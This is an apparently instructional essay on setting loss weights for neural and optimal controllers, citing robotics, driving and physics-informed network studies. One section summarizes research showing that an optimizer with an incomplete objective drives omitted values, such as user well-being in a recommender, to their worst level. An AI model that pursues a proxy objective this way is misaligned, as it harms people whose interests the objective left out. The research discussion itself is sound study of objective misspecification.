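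Murray applies this approach to an aircraft that hovers on its engine thrust, treating errors of 1 cm sideways, 10 cm in height and 5 degrees of tilt as equally bad. By the inverse-square rule, the weights should be in the ratio 100 to 1 to 1.3, with the angle in radians. But the printed weight for the angle is 0.70, which corresponds to a tolerance of about 7 degrees, not 5. Anyone who inherits a set of weights can convert them back into tolerances this way and check whether they are sensible. In Murray's simulation, the aircraft moved sideways much faster than with equal weights on all states, but it oscillated slightly and needed large thrusts.

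The adjustments made after applying Bryson's rule can be large. *Implicit Predecessor-Based Region of Attraction Estimation and Robust Invariance Analysis* (2026) describes a controller for a two-wheeled robot that balances like an inverted pendulum. The design starts from Bryson's rule, then multiplies the weights on the four states by 10, 5, 50 and 0.1, and the weight on motor voltage by 250. The multiplier of 50 applies to an angle with a tolerance of 10 degrees. It raises that angle's priority relative to the other states, but because the voltage multiplier is five times as large, the angle counts only a fifth as much against voltage as it would under Bryson's rule.

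A designer who tunes weights by trial and error also needs a fixed standard, or they may end up adjusting the weights until the result looks familiar. *Automatic LQR Tuning Based on Gaussian Process Global Optimization* (2016) uses two sets of weights for this purpose. The tuning program varies the design weights, which produce the controller, and scores each result with performance weights that never change. A neural network's loss weights can likewise vary freely from run to run, as long as the tolerances for judging the finished controller stay the same.

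### Neural controllers that trade away physics

A low weight can make a neural network sacrifice a requirement that no designer would consider negotiable, such as obeying the laws of physics. Physics-informed neural networks learn the solution to an equation by training on the residual, the amount by which their output violates that equation. To solve a control problem, the designer adds the control objective to the loss, which makes the residual one term in a weighted sum.

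*Dual-Network PINNs for Optimal Control* (Tahimi and Vieira da Silva Junior, 2026) tests this on a 1 kg mass attached to a spring and a damper. The mass starts 1 m from its resting position and must be back there, at rest, after 5 seconds. One network gives the mass's position over time and another gives the force applied to it. The cost is the integral of the squared position plus 0.1 times the squared force, and its minimum, computed by classical methods, is 0.687.

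Without a weight on the physics term, training let the motion depart from the equation and so brought the cost well below this minimum, which is impossible for a real mass. The mean squared residual was about 0.001, equivalent to a typical unexplained force of 0.03 N when the largest real force is 2.3 N. The computed force would therefore not produce the predicted motion, even though the error would look small in a training log.

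A weight of 1,000 on the physics term restored the intended priority of physics over cost. The residual fell to 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the cost was 0.68716, compared with 0.68723 from the more accurate classical method. The network's cost is still 0.01 percent below the minimum, which could be numerical error or a small remaining violation of the physics that lowers the cost. Tahimi and Vieira da Silva Junior chose 1,000 after a few preliminary runs and report results from a single random seed, so the experiment shows that the weight matters but not how large it has to be.

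The weight of 0.1 on squared force expresses a preference, and another engineer could reasonably choose 0.2. The weight of 1,000 does not, because no improvement elsewhere in the loss would justify a motion that cannot happen. A finite weight only penalizes violations, while a hard limit would rule them out. The benchmark needs no weight for the start and end conditions because the formula for the position satisfies them whatever the network's parameters are.

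A weight that suits one problem may be useless for another. Mowlavi and Nabi (2021), in *Optimal control of PDEs using physics-informed neural networks*, put the weight on the control objective instead of the physics, so a high value favors the control objective at the expense of the physics. They tried 10 to 12 values on each of four equations, mostly from fluid dynamics. The best values were 100, 1, 0.001 and 30, a range of five orders of magnitude.

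Their method of choosing among these values is more useful than the values themselves. For each weight, they held the trained control fixed and trained a new network on the physics alone. They then computed the cost from the new network's solution and kept the control with the lowest cost. This removes the advantage of a control whose cost looked low only because the first network's solution violated the equation. Running a driving controller in a simulator serves the same purpose, since the simulator's physics does not depend on the loss weights.

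A low weight can also leave an error large without any gain elsewhere. In *Neural Architectures as Functional Priors in Physics-Informed Control Problems* (2026), Rubio Herranz, López Hernández and López Montes trained networks to discharge an electrical circuit, with weights of 1 on the physics, 100 on the start and end states and 0.001 on the energy of the control signal. One of the learned controls had an energy of 1.01, while the known minimum for the same task is 0.037. The minimum-energy control also obeys the circuit equation and reaches the target, so the extra energy was not needed for accuracy. Training had most likely stopped before reaching the front, and the trade-off rate applies only on the front. Removing all the excess energy would have lowered the loss by less than 0.001, so the low weight may explain why it remained. But all the runs used the same weights, so the experiment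 cannot separate the effect of the weight from that of the networks.

### When one output moves and the other hardly does

In some problems, changing a weight visibly affects one quantity but leaves another almost unchanged. Böttcher (2025), in *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks*, describes a block that must slide one unit of distance in one unit of time against friction, starting and ending at a speed of 1. A constant force of 1 requires the least work. Böttcher trained a network on the squared error in the final state plus the work multiplied by a weight μ. Across different values of μ, the block's path stayed close to the optimal one, but the force deviated noticeably from 1.

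The equations of the problem explain why. Suppose the speed varies as 1 + 0.05 sin(2πt) instead of staying at 1. The block still arrives on time and at the right speed, its position is never off by more than 0.016, and the work rises by about 0.1 percent, but the force swings by 32 percent in each direction. This swing barely changes either term of the loss, so neither a high nor a low μ does much to prevent it. On a real machine the swing could matter a great deal, for example by wearing out the motor, and a designer who checked only the path would miss it.

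Part of the deviation may come from poor training, since Böttcher deliberately used an unoptimised setup with a high learning rate and only 100 passes. Still, the example is a reason to inspect both the commands and the motion they produce after every change of weights. If the smoothness of the force matters, the loss needs a term for it.

### Objectives with a weight of zero

An objective left out of the loss has a weight of zero. As an objective's weight approaches zero, the trade-off rate grows without limit, and training will worsen that objective by any amount for the slightest improvement in the others. In the cart example, as r shrinks with q fixed, the controller gain and the effort grow without bound while the state error approaches zero. At r = 0 there is no best controller, because a higher gain is always better.

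Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse the general case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Increasing any attribute uses more of a limited resource, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The person gives a robot an objective that rises with J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the robot pursues it as far as the resource constraint allows.

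Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that counts toward its score. The score would then improve, so the state could not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers want the highest sum of four values, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values may add up to at most 100, so the highest possible sum is 20, with each value at 5. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and the other two values cannot fall below zero, revenue and engagement each end at about 7.1, the other two end at zero, and the sum is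 about 14.1. In their simulation, the sum rose at first and fell later, so an early test would have made the objective appear to work.

The first theorem leaves open whether the outcome is bad, since the lowest value of an omitted attribute might be tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions under which optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a compact set. Loosely, compactness means that going too far in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state. Compactness holds, for example, if utility and resource use both add up across attributes, every attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resource per unit, and the utility gained per unit of resource falls towards zero as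 an attribute grows.

For a learned controller, the assumption most likely to fail is that every attribute competes for the same resource. It fails for Böttcher's block. In a first experiment, the loss included only the error in the final state, not the work, yet the network learned a nearly constant force close to the optimum. Extra work does not help the block arrive more accurately, so minimizing the loss did not favour more work. The result still depended on the network's tendency towards smooth solutions, because many wasteful forces would have given an equally low loss.

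The effect of a zero weight also depends on the kind of training. If an imitation loss leaves out the gripper, the gripper command depends on the network's initial parameters and on whatever the shared layers learn for the other outputs, but training does not push it towards its worst value. In reinforcement learning, if the reward includes speed but not comfort, training favours giving up comfort wherever that saves time, which is much closer to the situation in the theorem.

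Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is to have the robot keep the omitted attributes at their current values. If its objective matches the person's utility for the rest, every gain on the objective is then a gain for the person. This is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of what was omitted. The second remedy is to revise the objective regularly, each time including the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource. They prove that this raises utility as long as the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how often the objective is revised. A designer can approximate this by measuring every known objective after each training run, including those with no term in the loss, and adding a term when one has fallen by more than its tolerance.

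## Check whether the outputs compete at all

A trade-off rate is only useful if the outputs compete. When one network can fit every output as well as separate networks could, any positive weights lead to the same errors, so tuning them does not help. A quick test is to train the controller twice, once with a weight ratio of 1 to 10 and once with 10 to 1, and compare the error on each output. If the errors differ no more than they do between two runs with identical weights, the outputs probably do not compete at that model size, amount of data and length of training.

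### A network small enough to solve by hand

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) analyses a network for which the effect of the loss weights can be worked out exactly. The network's hidden layer computes q numbers, each a linear combination of the sensor readings. Each of the k outputs is a linear combination of those same q numbers, with its own coefficients.

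Let ŷ_i be the best linear prediction of output i from the inputs, written as a list with one number per recorded frame. The squared error on output i is then the sum of two squared distances. The first is from ŷ_i to the recorded commands, and no linear network can remove it. The second is from the network's prediction to ŷ_i, and only this part can depend on the loss weights.

If q is at least k, the network has at least one hidden unit for each output. Every output then reaches its own optimum under any positive loss weights, and the Pareto front is a single point. If q is smaller than k, the outputs compete for the hidden units. To find the best network in that case, we multiply each list ŷ_i by the square root of its loss weight and make the results the columns of a matrix. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the matrix's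 total squared size each accounts for. The best network keeps the first q directions and loses the rest. Raising an output's loss weight scales up its column, which can change which directions the network keeps.

The smallest case has two outputs and one hidden unit. Suppose the targets ŷ_1 and ŷ_2 have squared sizes of 9 and 4. The hidden unit produces one pattern across the frames, and each output can only scale that pattern. If the pattern lies at an angle θ to a target, the best scaling leaves a fraction sin²θ of that target's squared size unexplained.

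Uncorrelated targets lie at right angles, so the weighted loss is

9 w_1 sin²θ + 4 w_2 cos²θ

This expression is linear in sin²θ, so its minimum is at one end of the range from 0 to 1. With weights that sum to 1, the network fits output 1 fully and sacrifices output 2 completely when w_1 exceeds 4/13, or about 0.31, and does the reverse when w_1 is lower.

If the targets lie at 60 degrees (a correlation of 0.5), one pattern can partly serve both. The second term becomes 4 w_2 sin²(60° − θ). The best angle now moves smoothly with the weights, from 13 degrees at equal weights to 43 degrees at weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

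| w_1 | w_2 | Unexplained if uncorrelated (output 1, output 2) | Unexplained at 60 degrees (output 1, output 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0%, 100% | 5%, 53% |
| 4/13 | 9/13 | every split ties | 25%, 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 100%, 0% | 46%, 9% |

Normalising the targets does not prevent the all-or-nothing result. If the two predictable parts end up the same size, the threshold is exactly at equal weights, where chance variation in the data determines which output the network drops. If the sensors predict one output better than the other, that output has the larger ŷ after normalisation, so equal weights favour it.

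### Sudden switches

Perfectly uncorrelated targets are rare, but nearly uncorrelated ones behave almost the same way. When the targets are 85 degrees apart (a correlation of 0.09), raising w_1 from 0.25 to 0.35 cuts output 1's unexplained share from 90 to 10 percent and raises output 2's from 5 to 84 percent. A designer who tried only weights between 0.5 and 0.9 would see poor results for output 2 at every setting and might conclude that the weights have no effect on it. This is why the test at the start of this section uses widely spaced ratios.

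Language models show a similar switch when the share of training data is varied instead of the loss weight. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies and counted how many facts from the biographies each model could reproduce. A model with 410 million parameters reproduced almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30 percent of the data or less, but 80 percent of the facts when biographies made up 40 percent of the data. At 20 percent, accuracy stayed near zero even after the model had seen each biography about 200 times.

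Their explanation treats the model's capacity as a knapsack to be filled with whatever lowers the loss most. Let r be the biographies' share of the data, p the frequency of each fact within the biographies, and m the reduction in the web-text loss from one more unit of capacity. Storing facts is worthwhile only when

r p > (1 − r) m

All the facts are equally frequent, so they all become worth storing at the same point, and accuracy jumps instead of rising gradually. A larger model has already captured more of the web text, which makes m smaller and lowers the threshold. The same weights may therefore sacrifice one output in the small version of a controller used for tuning and a different output at full size.

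The formula also suggests raising p by covering fewer facts more often, instead of increasing the share. Gu and colleagues found that keeping only a quarter of the biographies raised accuracy from near zero to 23.5 percent, and keeping 56 percent raised it to 39.8 percent, but at 62.5 percent it fell back to near zero. The same might apply to a controller's rare manoeuvres, so recording a few variants many times could work better than recording many variants once, but the experiments cover only language models.

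### Compromises that no weights can reach

With two outputs and one hidden unit, every Pareto optimal solution can be reached with some pair of weights, although for uncorrelated targets the intermediate ones only tie for best at the threshold. With three outputs, some Pareto optimal solutions can be out of reach for any choice of weights. Suppose three targets each have squared size 1 and lie at 60 degrees to one another, and the network has two hidden units. The most even compromise leaves 2/11 of each target unexplained, about 18 percent, and is Pareto optimal. The network can also fit any one target fully and leave 25 percent of each of the other two unexplained.

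Training to the minimum weighted loss never produces the even compromise, whatever the weights. If the weights sum to 1, the even compromise has a weighted loss of 2/11, or 0.182. The three lopsided solutions have losses of (25%, 25%, 0%), (25%, 0%, 25%) and (0%, 25%, 25%), and their weighted losses average 1/6, or 0.167. At least one of them must therefore have a weighted loss of 0.167 or less, which is lower than that of the even compromise.

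This example applies a proof from the appendix of Hu and colleagues to specific numbers. Their printed illustration is less convincing because its "balanced" solution is dominated by another. With the target vectors they list for it, the balanced solution explains about 22 percent of each target, while the other explains 96, 24 and 24 percent.

With one hidden unit, a weighted sum can reach the whole Pareto front if reversing the signs of some targets leaves no pair negatively correlated. These reversals don't affect what the network can fit, because the last layer can undo them. For three correlated outputs, the condition fails when one or all three of the correlations are negative. Under mild assumptions the condition is also necessary, and a similar one, on the inverse of the matrix of inner products between the targets, applies when the network is one hidden unit short. For targets drawn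 at random, the chance of meeting the one-unit condition shrinks exponentially with the square of the number of outputs. The proofs do not cover numbers of hidden units between these two cases, or nonlinear networks.

Hu and colleagues tested the prediction on robot data. The SARCOS dataset pairs the positions, velocities and accelerations of a robot arm's seven joints with the torque at each joint (Hu and colleagues describe seven arms instead). They used 40,000 training examples, three torques whose correlations fail the sign condition, and a network with one hidden unit. For each of 100,000 random sets of weights, they calculated the best possible network directly, so poor training can't explain the results. The solutions clustered near the corners and along parts of the edges of the front, where the network fits only one or two torques well, and left much of the centre empty.

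Two specialised multi-task optimisers, which set the balance between gradients during training, did reach the centre, but not reliably. Of 300 random starts for each, 102 runs of one and 60 of the other ended with an error above 1 on at least one torque, which on this standardised data is worse than always predicting the average. The plot leaves those runs out. The experiment shows that unreachable compromises exist for real torques in a very small network, but it gives little evidence of how often they matter in large ones. For large networks, Yang and colleagues note in the AutoScale paper that many large comparisons find that weighted sums do as well as the specialised methods or better.

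As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose training two or more networks with different weights and having the controller pick one at random with fixed probabilities. The expected error on each output is then the average of the networks' errors, weighted by those probabilities. In the three-target example, picking each lopsided network a third of the time leaves an expected 1/6 of each target unexplained, which is better than the even compromise. On the SARCOS data, mixtures of random pairs of networks filled the gap in the centre and dominated the specialised optimisers' solutions.

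However low the expected error, a controller that picks a network once per run still neglects some output in every run. If it picks again at each decision, its commands jump as it switches between networks. For squared errors, averaging the networks' predictions is better than choosing among them, and in the example it leaves only 1/12 of each target unexplained. But three networks with two hidden units each are together larger than one network with three hidden units, which would fit all three targets fully. Where memory and computing time allow, a wider network is the simpler remedy, and widening a finished controller also tests whether capacity was the problem.

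### Why large networks still compete

The argument so far implies that a modern network should have no trade-offs left between its outputs. Hu and colleagues prove that a nonlinear network with one shared hidden layer can fit every recorded command exactly if it has one hidden unit for each output of each frame, so 80,000 hidden units are enough for 40,000 frames and two outputs. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them or that they give good commands on new frames.

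Training often stops before the errors have settled, and until then the weights determine how fast each output improves. In a simple model, each output has its own parameters, and its prediction error shrinks at a rate proportional to the output's loss weight. By the time the squared error on steering has fallen to 1 percent of its initial value, the squared error on an equally difficult output with a quarter of the weight is still at 32 percent. Longer training would close this gap without changing the weights. The effect is weaker with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's gradient by its recent size.

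Regularisation makes the difference permanent. Many training scripts penalise large parameters to discourage the network from fitting noise. Suppose an output needs a parameter a to equal 1, and the loss is w(1 − a)² + 0.1a². The loss is lowest at a = w/(w + 0.1), which leaves a squared error of 0.008 when w is 1 and 0.25 when w is 0.1. The output is competing with the penalty rather than with another output, so dividing all the loss weights by ten would make every output worse, even though the ratios between them stay the same.

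A shortage of data can have a similar effect, because it limits how large a model the designer can usefully train. Wegel, So and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning* that when a single model has to solve competing tasks, good compromises may need a more flexible class of models than any task needs alone, and that such a class takes more data to train. For yes-or-no predictions scored as right or wrong, the number of labelled examples needed grows in proportion to the complexity of that class, and halving the permitted error quadruples that number. Knowing the best solution to each separate task does not reduce this requirement in general.

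For squared error and cross-entropy, however, they prove that unlabelled data can meet the need for extra data. The designer trains a simple model for each task on the labelled data, uses these models to label a larger unlabelled set, and trains the joint model on the result. A robotics team with hours of sensor recordings but few good demonstrations could try this before tuning the weights. The guarantee assumes that the unlabelled recordings come from the same situations as the labelled ones, which may not be true of recordings made while the controller is driving.

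Outputs can also compete for features that the network already has. Many robot policies start from a vision-language model trained on images and text from the internet, called the backbone, and add new parts that produce commands. In *Wiring Matters*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) took such a policy, with a backbone of 2 billion parameters, and added an output that predicts where in the image the gripper will next make contact. They trained this output alongside the commands. Without it, the policy succeeded in 93.1 percent of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. When the new loss could change the backbone, success fell to 85.5 percent overall, and to 62 percent on the tasks that test whether the robot pursues the goal named in the instruction. A model of this size probably didn't lack parameters. An and colleagues attribute the drop to damage to the backbone's language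 understanding, which the command loss alone had left largely intact.

### Sending each loss to its own parameters

If the damage comes from gradients on shared parameters, the designer can block some of them. A stop-gradient lets an added part read the backbone's features but prevents that part's loss from changing them. An and colleagues put a stop-gradient on the contact loss and found that performance was insensitive to the loss's weight. Their best version succeeded in 96.2 percent of attempts. Blocking the gradient prevented the harm but added little by itself. Most of the gain over the original policy came from feeding the contact predictor's features into the part that produces commands. When that connection was initialised at zero, so that it had little influence, success was about 93.5 percent.

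Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, stop the gradient of the command loss from reaching the backbone. That loss trains only a smaller network, called the action expert, which produces continuous commands from the backbone's features. The backbone learns about robot control from a separate loss, by predicting the same commands in a coarser, text-like code. Because the two losses act on separate parameters, the weight between them can be 1. In tests on real robots, letting the action expert's gradient reach the backbone made the policy worse at following instructions, except in some cases where training also included general image-and-text data. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists this kind of insulation among the refinements that apply across the main families of robot policy.

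Blocking can also remove something the policy needs. Driess and colleagues consider it sensible only if the backbone also learns to predict commands in some other way, and a policy with a frozen backbone scored zero in their tests. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *VLAFlow* that freezing the backbone preserved part of its general grasp of images and language, but the policy then did not make full use of the robot data to learn how actions change the scene. Freezing stops every loss from changing the backbone, so these results apply to a stop-gradient only where no other loss teaches the backbone about control. A designer who blocks a gradient should therefore compare the blocked and unblocked versions on every objective, including the one whose gradient is blocked.

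*Learning Functional Specialisation for Bimanual Robotic Control* (Li, Kuhlmann and colleagues, October 2026) tests the idea with two complete controllers for a simulated pair of muscle-driven arms. One hand had to follow a moving target while the other held its position against a push. The controllers were recurrent networks of 64 units. Each received all the sensor readings, exchanged signals with the other, and sent commands to both arms, with four times the gain on the opposite arm. In one scheme, the tracking loss trained only the left network and the holding loss only the right. In the other, both losses, weighted equally, trained both networks. The hands either kept their roles throughout training or swapped them in half of the trials.

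The table shows the share of trials in which both hands succeeded when the right hand did the tracking. Each figure is an average over 64 settings of motor noise, energy penalty and communication delay, with five training runs per setting.

| Training | Fixed roles | Varied roles |
|---|---|---|
| Separate losses | 81.3% | 28.0% |
| Shared losses | 71.1% | 41.4% |

With fixed roles, separate losses lowered the average holding error from 8.0 to 6.8 mm and the tracking error from 14.0 to 13.5 mm, and the arms used less energy. All three improved in the same architecture, so on average shared training had stopped at a point that was not Pareto optimal. The gain probably came from easier training rather than from settling a real trade-off, which fits with the short training of at most 2,000 updates. Li and colleagues did not vary the weights between tracking and holding, so the comparison does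 not show how much of the gain better weights could have produced.

When the hands' roles varied, separate losses did worse than shared ones, probably because of the wiring. The left network learned only from the tracking loss but mostly influenced the right hand. When the left hand had to track, the network with the strongest connection to it had learned only from the holding loss. Sending losses to separate parameters works best when each set of parameters also controls the part of the machine that its loss measures.

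Controllers trained with fixed roles also depended on each hand keeping its role. When the hands swapped roles after training, success with separate losses fell from 81.3 to 0.9 percent. Controllers trained with shared losses and fixed roles showed a similar dependence, so the lack of variety in training probably explains most of the drop. With shared losses and varied roles, success fell only from 41.4 to 39.9 percent.

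The separation was also incomplete, because both losses still included the energy penalty. The weight on that penalty determined how much accuracy each network gave up on its own task to save energy. With fixed roles, the advantage of separate losses grew to 17 percentage points at the highest level of motor noise, but it shrank towards zero as the energy penalty rose.

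## Set the weights when a controller learns from demonstrations

If the outputs do compete, the designer should choose weights according to how each output's error affects the task. The size of the error is a poor guide to that effect. On an empty road, driving 1 m/s too slowly for a few seconds does no harm, but pointing the front wheels 1 degree too far to one side for the same time can take the car out of its lane. For driving, the designer can use simple geometry to turn these effects into weights, but for grasping and pressing, the designer usually has to measure the effects.

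### From a command error to an error on the road

Suppose the full-size car drives at 10 m/s, and an error in one of its commands lasts for 2 seconds, or 20 m of road. A speed error of 0.5 m/s then leaves the car 1 m ahead of or behind where it should be. For steering, the result depends on what the output stands for. If it is the direction of travel, an error of 1 degree moves the car 20 × tan 1°, or 0.35 m, sideways. If it is the angle of the front wheels, the car follows an arc, and the sideways movement is about

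(tan 1° / wheelbase) × distance² / 2

With a wheelbase of 2.7 m this comes to 1.3 m, nearly four times as much.

An output's task sensitivity is the displacement per unit of command error. Its margin is the largest acceptable displacement, which depends on the road. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 1.8 m wide has 0.85 m to spare on each side. A driver who keeps a two-second gap at 10 m/s is 20 m behind the next car, and the designer might accept losing a quarter of that gap, or 5 m. Dividing the sensitivity by the margin and squaring the result gives the weight.

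| Output | Task sensitivity | Margin | Weight on the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-wheel angle | 1.3 m per degree | 0.85 m | 2.3 |
| Direction of travel | 0.35 m per degree | 0.85 m | 0.17 |
| Speed | 2 m per m/s | 5 m | 0.16 |

A controller that outputs the front-wheel angle should weight the squared angle error, in degrees, about 14 times as heavily as the squared speed error, in metres per second. For a controller that outputs the direction of travel, the two weights are almost equal.

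In general, the loss is

L = Σ (k e / d)²

summed over the outputs, where e is the error, k the task sensitivity and d the margin. Each term reaches 1 when an error uses up its margin, as in Bryson's rule. But Bryson's rule starts from a tolerance for each quantity, while here the tolerance for a command, d/k, follows from the task. This can change the answer a great deal. The earlier example of Bryson's rule assumed a steering tolerance of 0.1 rad and arrived at written weights of 1 for steering and 4 for speed. If the steering output is the front-wheel angle, an error of 0.1 rad would move the car about 7 m sideways over 20 m. With the same normalisation (standard deviations of 0.1 rad and 4 m/s), the weights in the table become 76 for steering and 2.6 for speed, a ratio of about 30 to 1 in the other direction.

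When two outputs move the same part of a machine, the loss should add their effects before squaring. If a robot holds a tool 10 cm long, a sideways error x in the hand and a rotation error φ displace the tip by x + 0.1φ. If the hand is 1 cm too far left but its rotation moves the tip 1 cm to the right, the tip is in the correct place, yet separate terms would penalise both errors in full. The combined term, (x + 0.1φ)², is better for pressing a button, where only the tip's position matters. Inserting a plug also requires the correct angle, so the rotation needs its own term as well.

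### Weights that change with the situation

A single pair of weights cannot suit every road. At 20 m/s, an error that lasts 2 seconds covers 40 m, so the sensitivity of the front-wheel angle is four times as high and its weight 16 times as high. A two-second gap is also 40 m, which doubles the margin for speed errors and cuts their weight to a quarter. The ratio of the steering weight to the speed weight therefore rises 64-fold. In a queue that moves at 2 m/s, with only 1 m of the gap to spare, speed instead has the larger weight, at 4, and steering has a weight of about 0.004.

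These figures exaggerate the difference, because a working controller would correct a drift on the motorway in less than 2 seconds. The duration of the error is the least certain number in the calculation, yet the weight on the front-wheel angle grows with its fourth power and the weight on speed with its square. A designer can estimate the duration by running an early version of the controller in a simulator and measuring how long the error on each output keeps the same sign.

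The training script can compute a separate weight for every frame from the recorded speed and gap, or the designer can choose outputs whose sensitivity varies less. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving network to predict where the car should be at ten moments over the next 2 seconds, and a conventional controller worked out the steering and acceleration. Position errors are already in metres, so they need no conversion that depends on the wheelbase or on how long a steering error lasts.

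The margins still differ by direction, with 0.85 m to spare across the road and 5 m along it, so a squared error across the road should count about 35 times as much as one along it. But the main position loss that Bansal and colleagues used divides the map into 20 cm squares and depends only on the probability that the network gives to the correct square. It therefore penalises a near miss as much as a distant one, in any direction.

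Geometry can provide a starting ratio between the steering and speed weights, but only a closed-loop test can show whether that ratio is good. Neither the ChauffeurNet experiments nor those on Couto and colleagues' miniature car vary it. A designer could test it in a driving simulator such as CARLA by training the same network on the same data with the steering weight at a tenth of its calculated value, at that value and at ten times it, repeating each setting with several random seeds, and counting lane departures and rear-end collisions separately. If the network outputs throttle and brake instead of speed, each needs its own sensitivity, because a braking error shortly before a stop can do far more harm than a throttle error of the same size.

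### Tolerances that differ by direction

To find how much error makes a grasp slip or a button fail to register, the designer can replay a successful demonstration with a constant error added to one output, and increase the error until the task fails. No simple formula gives this threshold. The test should cover errors in both directions, since the tolerance may be much smaller in one of them.

In *WorldToken*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated task where this asymmetry decides the result. A two-armed robot puts three coloured blocks in order by swapping them in pairs and presses a button after each swap. An attempt succeeds only if the blocks are in the correct order, the right gripper is open and the button is pressed down more than 5 mm. The network outputs target positions for 14 joints, and the standard loss weights every joint equally after normalisation.

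With this loss, the robot succeeded in 13 of 100 attempts. In 86 of the 87 failures, it arranged the blocks correctly but didn't press the button far enough. In half of those 86 attempts, the button never went down more than about 0.5 mm while the blocks were in place, and the deepest press in any of the 86 was 4.65 mm.

The modified loss applies when the left arm moves down in the demonstration. It splits the error in that arm's joint positions into a part along the demonstrated descent and a remainder, which keeps its normal weight. Along the descent, a command that goes between 1.5 and 4 mm further than the demonstration has no penalty. Going beyond 4 mm has three times the standard weight, and falling short of 1.5 mm has 48 times. The modified loss therefore penalizes an exact copy of the demonstrated descent as much as the standard loss would penalize an error of about 10 mm.

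The network trained with the modified loss succeeded in 95 of the same 100 starting situations, including 82 where the standard one had failed and every one where it had succeeded. Both networks reached the right arrangement of blocks almost every time (98 and 99 attempts), so the gain came almost entirely from the button, which had a far smaller tolerance than the block positions. In nearly all successful attempts with the modified loss, the robot followed the demonstrated order of swaps, and its largest placement error was typically about 1.6 cm.

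The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the heavier weight, because the modified loss also moves the target by 1.5 to 4 mm and the two training runs used different versions of the code. Even if the new target had made every press 4 mm deeper, at least half of the failed presses would still have missed the threshold, which suggests that the heavier weight contributed. Two more runs with identical code, one that only moves the target and one that only changes the weights, would separate the effects of the two changes.

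### Gripper accuracy against arm accuracy

In *VeriTouch*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate from video the position and orientation of a robot's hand and how far its gripper has closed. They use the network to add commands to generated videos, from which other controllers then learn. The network's loss resembles the general form above. It divides the position error by 2 cm, the orientation error by 5 degrees and the gripper error by 5 percent of the gripper's range, then multiplies the results by 1, 0.25 and 3, respectively.

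Despite its factor of 3, the gripper term is the smallest of the three at typical errors. It is quadratic for small errors, while the position and orientation terms are proportional to the error. At the average errors on test videos (5.5 mm, 2.2 degrees and 0.9 percent), position contributes about 0.28, orientation 0.11 and the gripper 0.05. Additional terms penalise errors in the hand's movement between frames, but they cover only position and orientation, so they further reduce the gripper's share of the loss.

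Wang and colleagues tested which parts of the network mattered by removing them one at a time and retraining the network. A real robot then replayed the motions that each version extracted from the same 50 recordings.

| Version of the network | Position error | Rotation error | Gripper error | Successful replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5.5 mm | 2.2° | 0.9% | 47 of 50 |
| Without additional image features | 4.8 mm | 1.9° | 1.2% | 44 of 50 |
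| Without fine spatial detail | 6.1 mm | 2.3° | 0.9% | 41 of 50 |
| Without context from nearby frames | 5.7 mm | 2.4° | 0.9% | 40 of 50 |
| Without a correction to the gripper estimate | 6.0 mm | 2.0° | 1.3% | 37 of 50 |

Removing the additional image features made the hand's position and orientation more accurate and the gripper less accurate. The robot had three fewer successes, a difference that could easily be chance. Removing the gripper correction raised the gripper error by 49 percent. On a task with a pullback toy car, success fell from eight of ten replays to four, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. The drop from 47 to 37 successful replays over all five tasks is more convincing. Gripper accuracy cannot fully explain the drop in success, because the version without context from nearby frames did almost as badly with a nearly unchanged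 gripper error.

All five versions used the same loss weights, so the experiment does not show what a different gripper weight would do, but it allows a rough check of the weight used. A score that counts the three errors equally, each divided by its reference value, ranks the five versions in the order of their replay success, except that it swaps the top two. Wang and colleagues also report a score that counts the gripper error three times. That score ranks the complete network first but places the version without additional image features fourth, although that version came second on the robot. The replays therefore don't clearly support tripling the gripper's weight. Five versions are too few to settle the question, and the replays cover only five of the eight tasks used to measure the errors. With more versions, a designer could use this comparison to fit the weights to the robot's results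 without retraining for every candidate set of weights.

### Copying the driver against avoiding collisions

One comparison in the ChauffeurNet experiments changes only a loss weight, although the experiments date from 2018 and driving networks have changed a great deal since. The loss has two groups of terms. The imitation terms compare the car's predicted position, heading, speed and outline with those of the human-driven car. The environment terms penalise a predicted path that overlaps another vehicle, leaves the road or strays from the recorded route, and also train the network to predict the road area and the movement of other road users.

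Human drivers in the recordings never collided, so a network that has learned to copy them would get almost no signal from the collision term. Bansal and colleagues therefore added examples in which they displaced the car by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees and fitted a smooth path back to the original one. Some of these artificial paths run through other vehicles or off the road, so the imitation terms reward the same path that the environment terms penalise. The artificial examples had a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the network would not learn to swerve.

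Halving the weight on the imitation terms, with everything else the same, made the car better at returning to its lane. With the full weight, it recovered in about half of 20 simulated situations where it started off course, mainly those with a low starting speed. With half the weight, it recovered in all of them. The change did little when the car had to pass a vehicle parked at the side of the road, where it still collided about half the time.

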